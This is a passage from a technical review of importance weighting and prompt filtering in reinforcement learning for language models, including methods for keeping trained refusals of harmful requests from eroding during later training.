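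The plain rule also affects the KL penalty, which these runs included with a coefficient of 0.001. Rollouts in silent groups have zero advantage, so the rule never draws them. The penalty therefore acts only on the other rollouts, and no weight can correct for that. The 1% uniform share gives rollouts in silent groups a chance of being drawn, which brings them back under the penalty.

### Diagnostics to watch

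Some training libraries already log statistics on importance weights. verl (2025) records their mean, extremes, effective sample size and share of outliers. Swift's documentation page *Training-Inference-Mismatch* lists similar measures, along with the fraction of weights that the trainer cut or discarded. These statistics describe ratios between versions of the model, so a trainer with a prompt filter has to log its prompt weights separately.

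The table gives expected values for the example pool with a floor of 0.1 and batches of 100. It uses DPPO's scaling, with weights of 0.55 for high-scored prompts and 5.5 for low-scored ones.

| Diagnostic | Expected value | Likely cause of a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight | 1, with a standard deviation of 0.14 per batch | Wrong logged probabilities, if it lasts |
| Largest weight | 5.5 | Inclusion probabilities below the floor, if higher |
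| ESS as a share of the batch | 33% | More uneven selection, if falling |
| Share of the gradient from low-scored prompts | 17% | More informative prompts among those scored low, if rising |

Averaging the mean weight over 100 batches reduces its standard deviation to about 0.014, so an average of 0.9 would almost certainly indicate an error in the code.

There is no universal threshold for the ESS. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that truncated weights began to bias the update around the step when the ESS fell below half the batch. Those weights correct for changes in the model and get worse as it drifts. A prompt filter with a floor of 0.1 has an ESS of a third of the batch from the start, so a change in the ESS is more informative than its level.

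The trainer should also compute the ESS for each category. Suppose the filter keeps 50 of the pool's 250 harmful requests every time and the other 200 with probability 0.1. One pass generates about 70 groups for the category, but their ESS is only 30, which is too small to detect a modest fall in the refusal rate. The trainer could not see this problem from the whole pool's ESS of 1,818. Raising the floor for the 200 requests to 0.5 adds 80 groups and increases the category's ESS to 139.

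Of these measures, the heaviest prompts' share of the gradient is the best for detecting the predictor's mistakes. To compute it, the trainer multiplies each prompt's gradient length by its weight, then divides the sum for the heaviest prompts by the sum for the batch. In the example, low-scored prompts make up only 2% of informative groups but supply 17% of the batch's sum and two-thirds of the second moment. A rise in their share of the sum to 33% would mean that about half of the low-scored prompts were now informative, and the filter would need a higher floor or a better predictor.

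Measuring each prompt's gradient length separately can be slow, although Huang and colleagues report a method that measures it for single responses during the normal backward pass with negligible overhead. The sum of the absolute advantages in each group takes less compute and can serve as a substitute, because Mohri and colleagues found a correlation close to 1 between a rollout's absolute advantage and its gradient length.

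## Whether weighting improves the trained model

Inverse-probability weights make the average gradient of a filtered batch match the average over the pool. This doesn't guarantee a better model, because the weights also add noise, and a biased gradient can sometimes lead to an equally good solution. Training with and without the weights, while keeping everything else the same, shows whether they help. The earliest such comparisons, in supervised learning, had mixed results.

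### Active learning with few labels

Farquhar and colleagues, who devised the LURE weights for sampling without replacement, tested them on a simple model and a flexible one. The simple model was a straight line fitted to nonlinear data. A line can't fit such data everywhere, so the choice of training points determines where it makes errors. Active learning selected too many unusual points, which pulled the unweighted line away from the best fit. With the weights, the line nearly matched one fitted to the whole pool, and its error on new data fell.

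The flexible model was a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters, trained to recognize handwritten digits. The weights removed the bias in the estimated loss without raising its variance, yet networks trained with them did slightly worse on test images. In tests on clothing images, on a balanced set of digits and with another type of Bayesian network, the weights either made little difference or made results slightly worse.

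Farquhar and colleagues explain this by two opposite errors. Active learning picks hard examples, so the average training loss overstates the loss on typical data. Overfitting makes the training loss too low, because a model fits examples it has trained on better than new ones. For the digit network, the two errors were of similar size and partly canceled, so correcting only one could do harm. The straight line hardly overfitted, so little of the error from picking hard examples was canceled.

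*Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) tested this explanation on networks that favor simpler functions when data are scarce. These networks overfitted less than one of the types Farquhar and colleagues had used, so the weights should have helped. On three regression datasets, with 40 repetitions each, the weights removed the sampling bias but left the test loss essentially unchanged. This result is somewhat hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about whether overfitting was smaller than the sampling bias in these networks.

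Murray and colleagues also dispute the idea that the errors cancel. A model's expected error is its squared bias plus its variance, and they argue that overfitting is part of the variance, which can only add to the total. They hypothesize instead that the weights removed some bias and added about as much variance. This would explain both sets of results, but they did not measure the added variance.

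### Weights that fade during long training

Weights can also lose their effect as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each and class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labeled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they had no clear effect on that number. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test labels, while networks that differed only in their random seed agreed on 78%. The 82% figure compares majority votes of nine networks, which vary less than single networks. The weights' effect also faded in a language model fine-tuned to detect paraphrases.

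The cause lies in the shape of the loss. Once a network classifies an example correctly and confidently, its loss is about e^(−m), where m is the margin between its scores for the right and wrong answers. Multiplying the loss by a weight w gives

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 256, or about 5.5. If the network can classify every training example correctly, further training keeps raising the margins, and a fixed shift of 5.5 matters less and less. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later provided a formal theory of this effect.

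In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the importance weights' influence. The penalty keeps the margins from growing indefinitely, so the network has to trade off fitting some examples against fitting others. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, had no such effect.

### InfoBatch with and without its weights

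Qin and colleagues tested this directly for InfoBatch, which drops low-loss examples at random and gives larger weights to the low-loss examples it keeps. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, an image dataset, for two sizes of network. "Full final epochs" means the trainer stopped dropping examples near the end of training.

| Training method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| All the data | 78.2% | 80.6% |
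| Random dropping, no weights | 77.3% | 79.7% |
| Low-loss dropping, no weights | 77.5% | 79.9% |
| Low-loss dropping, weights | 78.1% | 80.3% |
| Low-loss dropping, full final epochs, no weights | 77.7% | 80.0% |
| Low-loss dropping, full final epochs, weights | 78.2% | 80.6% |

The weights added 0.4 to 0.6 points, compared with standard deviations of 0.2 or 0.3 between runs. This gain may come from removing bias, but it could also come from larger updates, since the weights increase the size of each update to compensate for the smaller number of updates.

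Another of their experiments suggests that little of the gain came from correcting bias. They dropped a third of the examples at random, gave all the remaining examples the same weight and used the full data in the final epochs. Random dropping creates no selection bias for the weights to correct, yet ResNet-50 reached 80.5%, 0.8 points above random dropping without the weights or the full-data epochs. The corresponding gain for low-loss dropping was 0.7 points. Longer steps are one possible explanation, though the optimizer in these runs normalizes each layer's gradient, which should cancel much of a uniform increase in gradient size.

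### What carries over to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates new responses at every step, so it can't overfit to a fixed set of labeled answers. The rewards for these responses reflect how well the current model does on a prompt. Canceling errors are therefore less likely to make weights harmful here. They still can, because the model can become better at its training prompts than at new ones, especially if the pool is small and training lasts many epochs.

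The fading effect is stronger in GRPO, because a prompt the model always solves has no reward gradient to weight. But most training stops well before the model always solves every prompt in the pool, in the phase where Byrd and Lipton found that weights still mattered. A KL penalty should also preserve some of the weights' influence, as the L2 penalty does, because it trades off higher rewards against staying close to the reference model.

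The added noise carries over in full because it depends on how unevenly the trainer samples prompts, not on whether the responses are fresh. The difficulty of separating the effect of weighting from that of step length also carries over. Given these mechanisms, weights seem most likely to help when the predictor is often wrong, the model can't yet solve most of the pool and batches are large enough to average out the noise.

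### A test on masks

*Informed Masking* (Yu, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026) compares weighted and unweighted selection in a reinforcement learning experiment, but it selects parts of responses instead of prompts. It studies diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually filling in masked tokens. Calculating the exact probability of a response takes too much computation for these models, so the trainer hides some of the response's tokens and measures how well the model restores them. It usually uses only two to four such masks, or sets of hidden tokens, per response.

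Most methods choose the hidden tokens uniformly. Informed Masking favors tokens that the surrounding text largely determines, such as formatting or a value that follows from earlier reasoning. A setting d controls the strength of this preference. The most favored token is e^d times as likely to be picked on the first draw as the least favored, a ratio of 1.6 at d = 0.5 and 7.4 at d = 2. The weighted version multiplies each hidden token's contribution by the ratio of the token's probability under uniform selection to its probability under biased selection.

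Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with both versions. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 (competition problems) and Countdown (an arithmetic puzzle), averaged over three response lengths. Uniform masking scored 35.5% on MATH-500 and 60.6% on Countdown.

| Preference d | MATH-500, no weights | MATH-500, weights | Countdown, no weights | Countdown, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
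| 0.5 | 37.3% | 37.2% | 61.3% | 62.4% |
| 1.5 | 37.0% | 37.1% | 63.3% | 63.0% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 36.8% | 66.2% | 65.1% |

The weights changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points on MATH-500 and 1.1 points on Countdown, and did not consistently raise or lower it. The Countdown test has 256 problems, so 1.1 points is about three problems. Yu and colleagues conclude that the improvement over uniform masking comes from choosing better tokens to hide, and they keep the simpler unweighted version.

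The weighted version is not exactly unbiased, however, because the trainer picks tokens without replacement but the weights use the probabilities for a single draw. If the trainer hides nearly every token in a response, each token is almost certain to be hidden whatever its score, yet the weights still differ by a factor of up to e^d. The comparison therefore includes some overcorrection.

The experiment's more important limitation for prompt filtering is that it never leaves out a whole prompt. Each mask may hide different tokens, and the rest of the response still contributes to training. The experiment shows that moderately uneven weights need not hurt training, but it can't show whether they help a model learn from prompts that a filter rarely selects.

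### The run missing from DPPO

DPPO already applies inverse-probability weights to prompts, so it is the natural place to test them. Zhu and colleagues vary the group size, pruning rates, pruning direction and modules in use, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a run with the same pruning and no weights.

DPPO's lead over GRESO, the unweighted filter, can't be attributed to weighting alone, because DPPO also selects prompts by a different rule, prunes individual rollouts and packs short prompts together. Zhu and colleagues liken the packing to a larger batch, which would mean less noise per update and fewer updates per epoch.

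The runs that pruned only prompts come closer to testing the method's central claim, that pruning with weights preserves GRPO's objective. At a pruning rate of 50%, accuracy on MATH changed by −0.1 to +1.6 points across six models. An unbiased gradient should produce small changes like these, but they would be unsurprising even without weights, since GRESO roughly matched dynamic sampling without using any.

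When the filter pruned the high-scored half of the prompts instead of the low-scored half, accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 94.2% to 93.1%. With correct weights, both rules have the same expected gradient, but pruning the high-scored half is noisier because it puts large weights on the prompts with the largest gradients. The drop fits Murray and colleagues' idea that variance can outweigh a reduction in bias, but it is small and appears to come from single runs.

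Noise did not visibly hurt DPPO with the normal rule. Zhu and colleagues calculate that pruning at a rate of 0.9 can triple the variance that comes from the responses, yet the 4-billion-parameter model scored 80.2% on MATH at that rate and 78.1% at 0.5. These runs changed rollout pruning along with prompt pruning, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the prompt weights.

### When uninformative prompts do harm

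Weighting restores the influence of low-scored prompts, which helps only if that influence is good for the model. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, argue that this influence can be harmful. They train agents on multi-turn tasks such as Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using an objective that includes a KL penalty and an entropy bonus.

When Wang and colleagues sorted prompts by how much the reward varied within each group, the reward gradient was larger for prompts with more variation, while the gradient from the penalty and bonus stayed about the same. The penalty and bonus therefore dominate the update on prompts with nearly equal rewards. They link this to template collapse, their term for reasoning that still varies but no longer depends on the problem. They detect it by checking whether each piece of reasoning fits its own prompt better than the other prompts in the batch.

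Their remedy ranks prompts by reward variance after the rollouts and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total, usually 90%. In one Sokoban experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, this kept about 3.2 of every eight prompts and raised the success rate from 12.9% to 23.6%. They also trained four models, each on a different quarter of the prompts in every batch:

| Prompts used | Success rate |
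|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% |
| Second quarter | 19.5% |
| Third quarter | 10.7% |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% |

The low scores in the bottom half show that these prompts teach little by themselves. The comparison with unfiltered training is better evidence that they do harm, because the unfiltered model also trained on the informative prompts and still did worse. The size of the effect is uncertain, because two comparisons of what appears to be the same setup give different success rates: 12.9% and 15.6% without filtering, and 23.6% and 28.9% with it.

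Most of these experiments used PPO, which compares rewards with a learned prediction instead of the group's mean. Under PPO, uninformative prompts, whose responses all earn the same reward, can still produce nonzero advantages and so add noise that GRPO would avoid. With GRPO, filtering changed the four reported task scores by +9.0, −3.0, +1.2 and +2.2 points, an average of 2.4, although the paper reports 3.7. The 3-point drop was on FrozenLake, a navigation game with random movements. In another GRPO run on that game, filtering lowered the score by 5 points. Reward variance differed little between prompts there, so the filter mostly discarded useful data.

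This evidence is compatible with keeping low-scored prompts in the sample, because Wang and colleagues filter after the rollouts and so still measure every prompt they draw. Their results support excluding some groups from the update, but not skipping the measurement of prompts.

The weights need more care if the loss includes a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. In the example pool with a floor of 0.1, low-scored prompts make up 9% of an unweighted batch and have about the same share of influence on these two terms. Weighting the whole loss raises their share to 50%, which restores the unfiltered objective but also any harm the two terms cause. Lowering the coefficients may not be enough, since Wang and colleagues found that changing them rarely produced a clear improvement in performance.

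The KL penalty limits drift on prompts the model already handles well, while the entropy bonus pushes toward more varied responses whether or not the current ones are good. A team could therefore weight the reward gradient and the KL penalty but leave the entropy bonus unweighted or remove it. *RAGEN-2* measures success only on the training tasks, so its experiments can't show how much protection against drift the model loses when a filter drops prompts from the KL penalty.

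### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would train the same model with and without prompt weights, keeping the filter, exploration floor and rollout budget the same. It should use plain GRPO without a KL penalty, entropy bonus, rollout pruning or packing, so that the weights affect only the reward gradient. A third set of runs with uniform sampling would show whether filtering was worthwhile.

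Each version needs its own learning rate. In the example pool with a floor of 0.1, suppose 20% of the low-scored prompts are informative and all informative groups have the same gradient. If the weights average 1, the unweighted update is about 1.5 times as long as the weighted one. A comparison at a single learning rate would partly measure this difference in length.

The experiment should also include known filter mistakes. Before training, the experimenters could choose 500 informative prompts at random and force the predictor to score them low throughout. If weights correct for a bad predictor, the weighted runs should do better than the unweighted runs on these prompts and on similar held-out ones. Average benchmark accuracy might barely change, because it combines the gain on neglected prompts with any loss from noise on the rest.

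Repeating the runs with batches four times as large and the same number of updates would separate the effects of noise and bias, because larger batches reduce only the noise. If the weights help only with the larger batches, noise was hiding their benefit in the original runs.

Many published comparisons use too few runs to show whether weighting improves the trained model. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.3 points between seeds, detecting a difference of two points with 80% power takes about seven runs with weighting and seven without. Detecting a difference of one point takes about 27 of each. Zhu and colleagues report about 102 GPU hours for training a 4-billion-parameter model on MATH with half of the candidate prompts pruned. At that rate, the 14 runs needed to detect a two-point difference would take about 1,400 GPU hours.

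Reported statistics can be weighted without waiting for this experiment. Farquhar and colleagues recommend weighting for evaluation even where it doesn't help training, because overfitting is no longer an issue once the model's parameters are fixed.

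## Protecting prompts the model already handles well, including safety prompts

Weights alone can't protect a prompt the model already handles well. If the model refuses a harmful request in all eight rollouts, the reward gradient is zero, whatever the weight. Weights matter only once the model sometimes fails on the prompt, and then only if the trainer samples the prompt and a rollout fails. The mixed rewards then produce a gradient that can correct the failure.

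This problem never goes away for safety prompts. A mathematics problem is usually informative while the model learns to solve it, but a team wants the model to refuse a dangerous request at every step of training. The more reliably the model refuses, the more likely the predictor is to skip the request.

### Why a reliable refusal gets a low score

If the model always refuses a request, a predictor is right to predict no training signal from its group of responses. MoPPS, GRESO and LEEPS would all tend to skip the request, and none of them estimates how much harm would follow if the model stopped refusing.

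Changing the algorithm doesn't help much. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that any baseline computed from the group gives zero advantage when all the rewards are equal, whether or not the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. An algorithm that used raw rewards would get a nonzero gradient from the group, but on average that gradient equals the gradient of the refusal rate, which is zero when the rate is at its maximum of 1.

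Some teams manually exclude prompts that the model already handles well. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) train a model to refuse disguised harmful requests. They leave benign prompts out of the reinforcement learning stage because the model already answers them well, so they would provide almost no gradient. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in safety training. Their Qwen models started with higher and less varied rewards than the Mistral models, so the gradients were smaller and training took three epochs instead of two.

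### How other prompts erode a refusal

The same parameters produce every response, so an update that improves answers to a mathematics problem can also change the response to a harmful request. As long as the model still handles the harmful request well, that request contributes no reward gradient to counteract the change.

The first part of the decline is hard to see. Suppose the model refuses a request with probability 0.999, which is a log-odds of 6.9, and updates from other prompts lower the log-odds by 0.01 per step:

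| Steps | Chance of refusing | Chance that a group of eight contains a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| 200 | 99.3% | 5.7% |
| 400 | 94.8% | 35% |
| 600 | 71% | 93% |

Even if a trainer sampled this request regularly, it would rarely encounter a failure in the first 200 steps. After 400 steps, about a third of the request's groups would contain a failure. Such a group has a reward gradient, so the update would counteract the decline. The steady decline in the table is calculated without these corrections, as if the filter always skipped the request.

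Uniform sampling also repairs lapses only after they appear, rather than preventing erosion. A filter with an exploration floor and correct weights has the same average gradient as uniform sampling, so it gives the same kind of protection, but with longer gaps between draws of any one request.

### How often mastered prompts lapse

*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) measured these lapses on reasoning problems. It calls the combined gain and loss of solved problems correct-set turnover. The main experiments train an 8-billion-parameter model on 123,000 problems with images and text, using GRPO without a KL penalty, batches of 256 and groups of eight responses. Validation accuracy leveled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising.

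They logged 1,275 reviews of previously mastered prompts, each with fresh rollouts. In 269 of these reviews (21%), the rollouts included both correct and wrong answers. Because these figures count reviews, one unstable prompt can be counted several times.

The 21% also overstates forgetting, because a prompt with a constant success rate of 0.95 can easily look mastered in one group and give a mixed result in the next. The cause hardly matters for judging a filter, though, since one review in five produced a gradient from a prompt that many filters would have skipped.

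In a separate experiment on timing, Qin and colleagues started from the same saved model and trained it again on the same mastered prompts, either immediately or after a delay. They counted how many of these prompts the model still solved in all 16 attempts. With a 20-step delay, retention was lower than with immediate review for most of the wait and improved once the prompts returned. The gap between early and delayed review grew as the delay increased from 5 to 10, 20 and 40 steps. Early review also gives the model extra practice, so the gap reflects both forgetting and missed practice.

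### A review queue

Their remedy, ReMind, adds a queue to the ordinary training loop:

1. When all eight rollouts for a new prompt are correct, the trainer adds the prompt to the queue with probability 0.25.
2. Every fifth step, the trainer fills a tenth of the batch from the front of the queue and generates fresh rollouts for those prompts.
3. If all the new answers are correct, the prompt leaves the queue. If any is wrong, the group contributes to the update and the prompt goes to the back of the queue.

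Reviews replace about 2% of the training prompts, so the number of rollouts per step stays the same. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.25 |
| MCPO, which penalizes drift on mastered prompts | 61.30 |
| Review of random mastered prompts | 62.40 |
| Review of random previously seen prompts | 62.92 |
| ReMind | 64.06 |

Three more ReMind runs averaged 64.18, with a standard deviation of 0.03, but GRPO's score comes from a single run. Adding ReMind to dynamic sampling raised the average from 61.02 to 64.46.

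About 70% of the improvement over GRPO came from reviewing previously seen prompts, regardless of which ones. These runs pass through the data once, so no prompt would return without a review step. Choosing only mastered prompts gave no advantage over choosing from all seen prompts. The further gain came with the queue, which returns to prompts the model no longer handles well. The average score fell from 63.19 to 62.83 when reviews increased from 4% to 10% of prompts.

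Even with a second epoch of training, GRPO ended with a lower validation accuracy (49.7%) than ReMind did after one epoch (53.9%).

These results may not apply to refusals. All the tasks involve reasoning about images, video or mathematics, and none involves safety. The benefit also depended on how reliably the starting model solved a problem. Qin and colleagues ran 64 attempts on each of 700 validation problems. ReMind's largest advantage over GRPO, more than six percentage points, was on problems the starting model solved 30% to 70% of the time. On the 87 problems the starting model solved more than 90% of the time, accuracy stayed near 98% with both methods. Refusals that a model learned before training are most like this last group.

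The queue also stops checking a prompt after one successful review. Of the prompts that had left the queue by step 200, the model later failed at least one of 16 attempts on 11.5%, compared with 15.3% of the same prompts under plain GRPO. Many of these lapses may have been slight, because a model with a 99% success rate on a prompt still fails at least one of 16 attempts 15% of the time. Randomly returning such prompts to the queue, with the same total budget, gave an average of 63.78, slightly below standard ReMind. Dropping prompts after a successful review is therefore reasonable for mathematics. For dangerous requests, where one failure can matter much more than a wrong answer to a math problem, a team should keep every prompt in the rotation.

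### Permanent removal

*ReNCE* does the opposite and permanently removes a prompt once its pass rate exceeds 80%. The paper reports that permanent removal was sufficient in its setting. ReNCE averaged 63.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 61.8% for DAPO, so a method that removes prompts permanently can still get good overall results.

However, the experiments don't test the effect of removal. They vary the training objective, the KL penalty and the pass rates allowed in the update, but every run removes mastered prompts from the pool. Removed prompts also get no further rollouts, so the training log doesn't record how many of them the model later fails. The results are still consistent with the evidence of turnover, because average accuracy can rise while the model starts failing some problems, as long as it learns to solve more than it loses.

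The 80% threshold is badly suited to safety prompts because seven refusals out of eight are enough to remove a prompt. If the model complied with a harmful request one time in ten, that request would have an 81% chance of removal on the first visit. In nearly half of those cases, the group would contain a harmful response that the trainer could have used to correct the model.

### How many draws it takes to catch a lapse

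Suppose the model lapses on 2% of the 200 mastered harmful requests in the example pool, which is four requests, and that any group for these four reveals the failure. If each draw from the category is random, the chance that n draws miss all four is 0.98^n. Getting this below 5% takes

n = log(0.05) / log(0.98) ≈ 149 draws

The category is 2% of the pool, so collecting 149 of its prompts by uniform sampling takes about 7,450 draws.

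Partial lapses take longer to find. If the model still refuses each of the four requests 95% of the time, a group of eight contains a failure with probability 0.34. Each draw from the category then has only a 0.67% chance of revealing a lapse, and 95% confidence takes about 444 draws, or roughly 22,200 uniform draws from the pool. In steps, with batches of 100, the waiting times are:

| Sampling | Category groups per step | Steps for complete lapses | Steps for 5% lapses |
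|---|---|---|---|
| 10% uniform reserve | 0.2 | 745 | 2,220 |
| Floor of two places | 2 | 75 | 222 |
| Floor of five places | 5 | 30 | 89 |

A uniform reserve is therefore too slow for a category of this size. A floor that reserves places for the category solves the problem and takes up a few percent of the batch. The calculation assumes that the lapse lasts throughout the wait. To detect a complete lapse within 50 steps, the team needs three places per batch.

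The trainer needs fewer draws if it avoids repeats. If it shuffles the 200 requests and works through them in order, 105 groups are enough to catch a complete lapse in four of them with 95% confidence. For the 5% lapses, two full passes (400 groups) have just under a 4% chance of missing all four.

Detecting lapses also takes fewer rollouts with smaller groups. If the model always complies on a lapsed prompt, one rollout is enough to reveal it, so 149 single rollouts are as reliable as 149 groups of eight, which take 1,192 rollouts. If the model complies only 5% of the time on lapsed prompts, the saving is smaller, with 2,995 single rollouts matching 3,552 in groups. The trainer still needs a full group to repair any lapse it finds. Gholipour and colleagues describe methods that give low-priority prompts fewer rollouts instead of none. For refusals, this could mean sampling two rollouts per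 request and a full group if the model complies in either.

A single failure can occur even if the model hasn't become less safe. If it refuses each request with 99.9% probability, 1,192 rollouts will contain about one compliant response on average, and the classifier that scores refusals also makes mistakes. The trainer should therefore sample the same request again. A second group of eight would contain another failure 0.8% of the time if the refusal rate is still 99.9%, but more than 99% of the time if it has fallen to 50%. If the rate has fallen only to 95%, the chance is 34%, so confirming a small decline takes several follow-up groups.

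### Evidence that later training erodes safety

How much safety a model loses depends on its later training. Sabbaghi and colleagues first trained models to respond safely, then fine-tuned them on general instructions or grade-school math. The safety reward fell as the models moved further from their starting point, although larger models lost less. Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed answers.

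They also ran one reinforcement learning experiment, using GRPO to make the models more helpful on 15,000 prompts. Safety scores fell for every version tested. Responses became longer, so the answers to harmful requests became more detailed. Training without any safety prompts resembles using a filter that skips them all, but a reward for helpfulness can directly conflict with refusing, unlike a reward for correct mathematics.

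Reinforcement learning generally causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained models on one task and measured the average change on five others, two of them safety datasets. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned an arithmetic puzzle, the average on the other tasks fell by 36.4 points with supervised fine-tuning but rose by 0.5 with GRPO. After training on instruction following, it fell by 27.8 points with supervised fine-tuning and 3.4 with GRPO. These averages can hide damage to safety, since a 17-point fall on one safety dataset would lower the average by 3.4 points even if the other four scores stayed the same.

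Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, report that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code maintained or improved safety on five sets of harmful prompts. They also derive a limit on how much safety can change under a KL penalty of strength β. For a given prompt, let g be the chance that a type of response succeeds at the trained task and s the chance that it is safe. Under the best policy for that prompt, the average of s changes by

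Cov(s, w) / mean(w), where w = e^(g/β)

This is the same formula as the bias of a filtered average, with responses in place of prompts. If success and safety are unrelated, the change is zero. But the result describes the ideal policy for each prompt separately, while a real model shares its parameters across prompts. Training on mathematics can weaken a refusal through these shared parameters, and the proof doesn't rule that out.

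*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that after this kind of training, refusal rates often collapse on questions a model should decline because it lacks the evidence to answer. Declining such questions differs from refusing a dangerous request, but a filter would also skip prompts on which the model reliably declines to guess.

The evidence suggests that training on mathematics or code alone poses a fairly small risk to refusals, and that training for helpfulness poses a larger one. Pools that mix both kinds of prompts therefore need more protection than the mathematics experiments suggest.

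If safety erodes, repairing it may take little data. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a model's internal signals to find the examples on which its refusals had weakened most. Fine-tuning on only the worst 1.3% reduced the attack success rate to below 5%. This repair also depended on first examining the examples to find the failures.

### The missing experiment on safety prompts

No published experiment appears to apply a predictive prompt filter to safety prompts during reinforcement learning and measure how the model then handles the skipped ones. The filters described so far were tested mainly on mathematics and other reasoning tasks, where a failure means one wrong benchmark answer.

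The nearest test, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026), uses a different training method, direct preference optimization, on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. Kumar, Smith and Yadav ordered the pairs from easy to hard and updated the reference model between stages. Across three models, this reduced harmful responses to unfamiliar prompts by 13.6 percentage points, and it matched the standard method's safety with 75% of the data. The models started with their safety training removed, so the study shows how selection affects whether models learn to refuse, not how it affects whether they keep refusing. The responses were also fixed in advance, so skipping a pair left no gap in the measurements of the current model.

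A direct test would train two models with the same filter, one with a floor for harmful requests and one without. Both runs should include a reward for helpfulness, because it discourages refusals. The test would then compare the models' refusal rates on the harmful requests the filter skipped and on similar requests outside the pool.

### Comparing the protections

The table compares five ways to protect the 200 refusals.

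| Protection | Slows drift before a lapse | Detects lapses | Repairs lapses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category floor | No | Yes | Yes | 2–5% of rollouts |
| Review queue | No | For prompts in the queue | Yes | About 2% of rollouts |
| KL penalty | Yes, on sampled prompts | No | Partly | Running the reference model |
| Training on stored refusals | Yes | No | Often | Extra computation in the update |
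| Separate safety evaluation | No | Yes, including outside the pool | No | 200 rollouts per pass |

A category floor is the simplest way to combine detection and repair, but importance weights can weaken the repair. If harmful requests are 2% of the pool but 5% of the batch, a weight that restores the pool's proportions multiplies their gradients by 0.4, so the correction for any lapse is less than half as strong as it would be without the weight. A team that wants the extra emphasis can give the category 5% of the target probability, which keeps the weight at 1.

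The floor should also cover harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. A filter would skip those the model already answers reliably, just as it skips harmful requests the model reliably refuses. But a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on the 200 harmful requests. Sabbaghi and colleagues included 1,000 harmless prompts alongside 1,000 harmful ones to discourage this overcaution.

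A review queue works well as an addition to the floor. The floor finds the first failure, and the queue brings that request back within a few steps instead of waiting for another random draw. On its own, a queue like ReMind's can miss lapses because it adds only a quarter of newly mastered prompts and doesn't recheck prompts that have left it. For a category of 200 requests, the trainer can avoid both problems by adding every request and never removing any, so the queue rotates through the whole category.

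A KL penalty acts earlier than a floor or a queue because it also applies to silent groups. It works better for refusals than for newly learned skills. The reference model already refuses harmful requests, so the penalty pulls the trained model toward refusing them too. On a problem the reference model couldn't solve, the penalty pulls the trained model toward failure. But if a filter skips harmful requests, the penalty no longer applies to them.

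The evidence that the KL penalty reduces forgetting is mixed. Chen and colleagues found about the same amount of forgetting with and without it, except when Llama models learned instruction following. MCPO adds a KL penalty on mastered prompts and also changes the weights on mostly correct ones. In the ReMind experiments, it gained one point over GRPO, while ReMind gained nearly four. Neither result isolates the effect on refusals, so a team that relies on the penalty should still measure them.

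Training on stored refusals also provides a gradient before the model lapses. The trainer saves good responses to harmful requests and occasionally increases their probability directly, as in supervised fine-tuning. Sabbaghi and colleagues generated new responses to 5% of their safety prompts and mixed them into later mathematics training, which helped preserve the safety reward. Training on stored responses requires no new rollouts, but without new rollouts the trainer can't detect a lapse. It can also teach the model to repeat a few fixed phrases.

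Their main method changes the original safety training instead, so that later updates do less damage. Its objective gives extra weight to the worst responses. When that extra weight is mild, the objective is roughly the mean reward minus a multiple of the reward's variance. After fine-tuning on mathematics, models trained this way kept more of their refusals than models trained with GRPO. The method complements an exploration floor but doesn't replace one because, like GRPO, it gets no reward gradient from a group with equal rewards.

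Of the five, only a separate evaluation can show whether protection extends beyond the pool. Running each of 200 requests once takes a quarter as many rollouts as a normal training step and is certain to reveal any request that the model now always answers. If four requests each fail 5% of the time, a single pass has only a 19% chance of finding a failure, so the team needs about 15 passes for a 95% chance. The evaluation should use requests that the trainer never draws, including disguised ones. Otherwise the floor could repair the 200 requests one by one while refusals weaken on similar requests, and both the training log and the evaluation would look normal.
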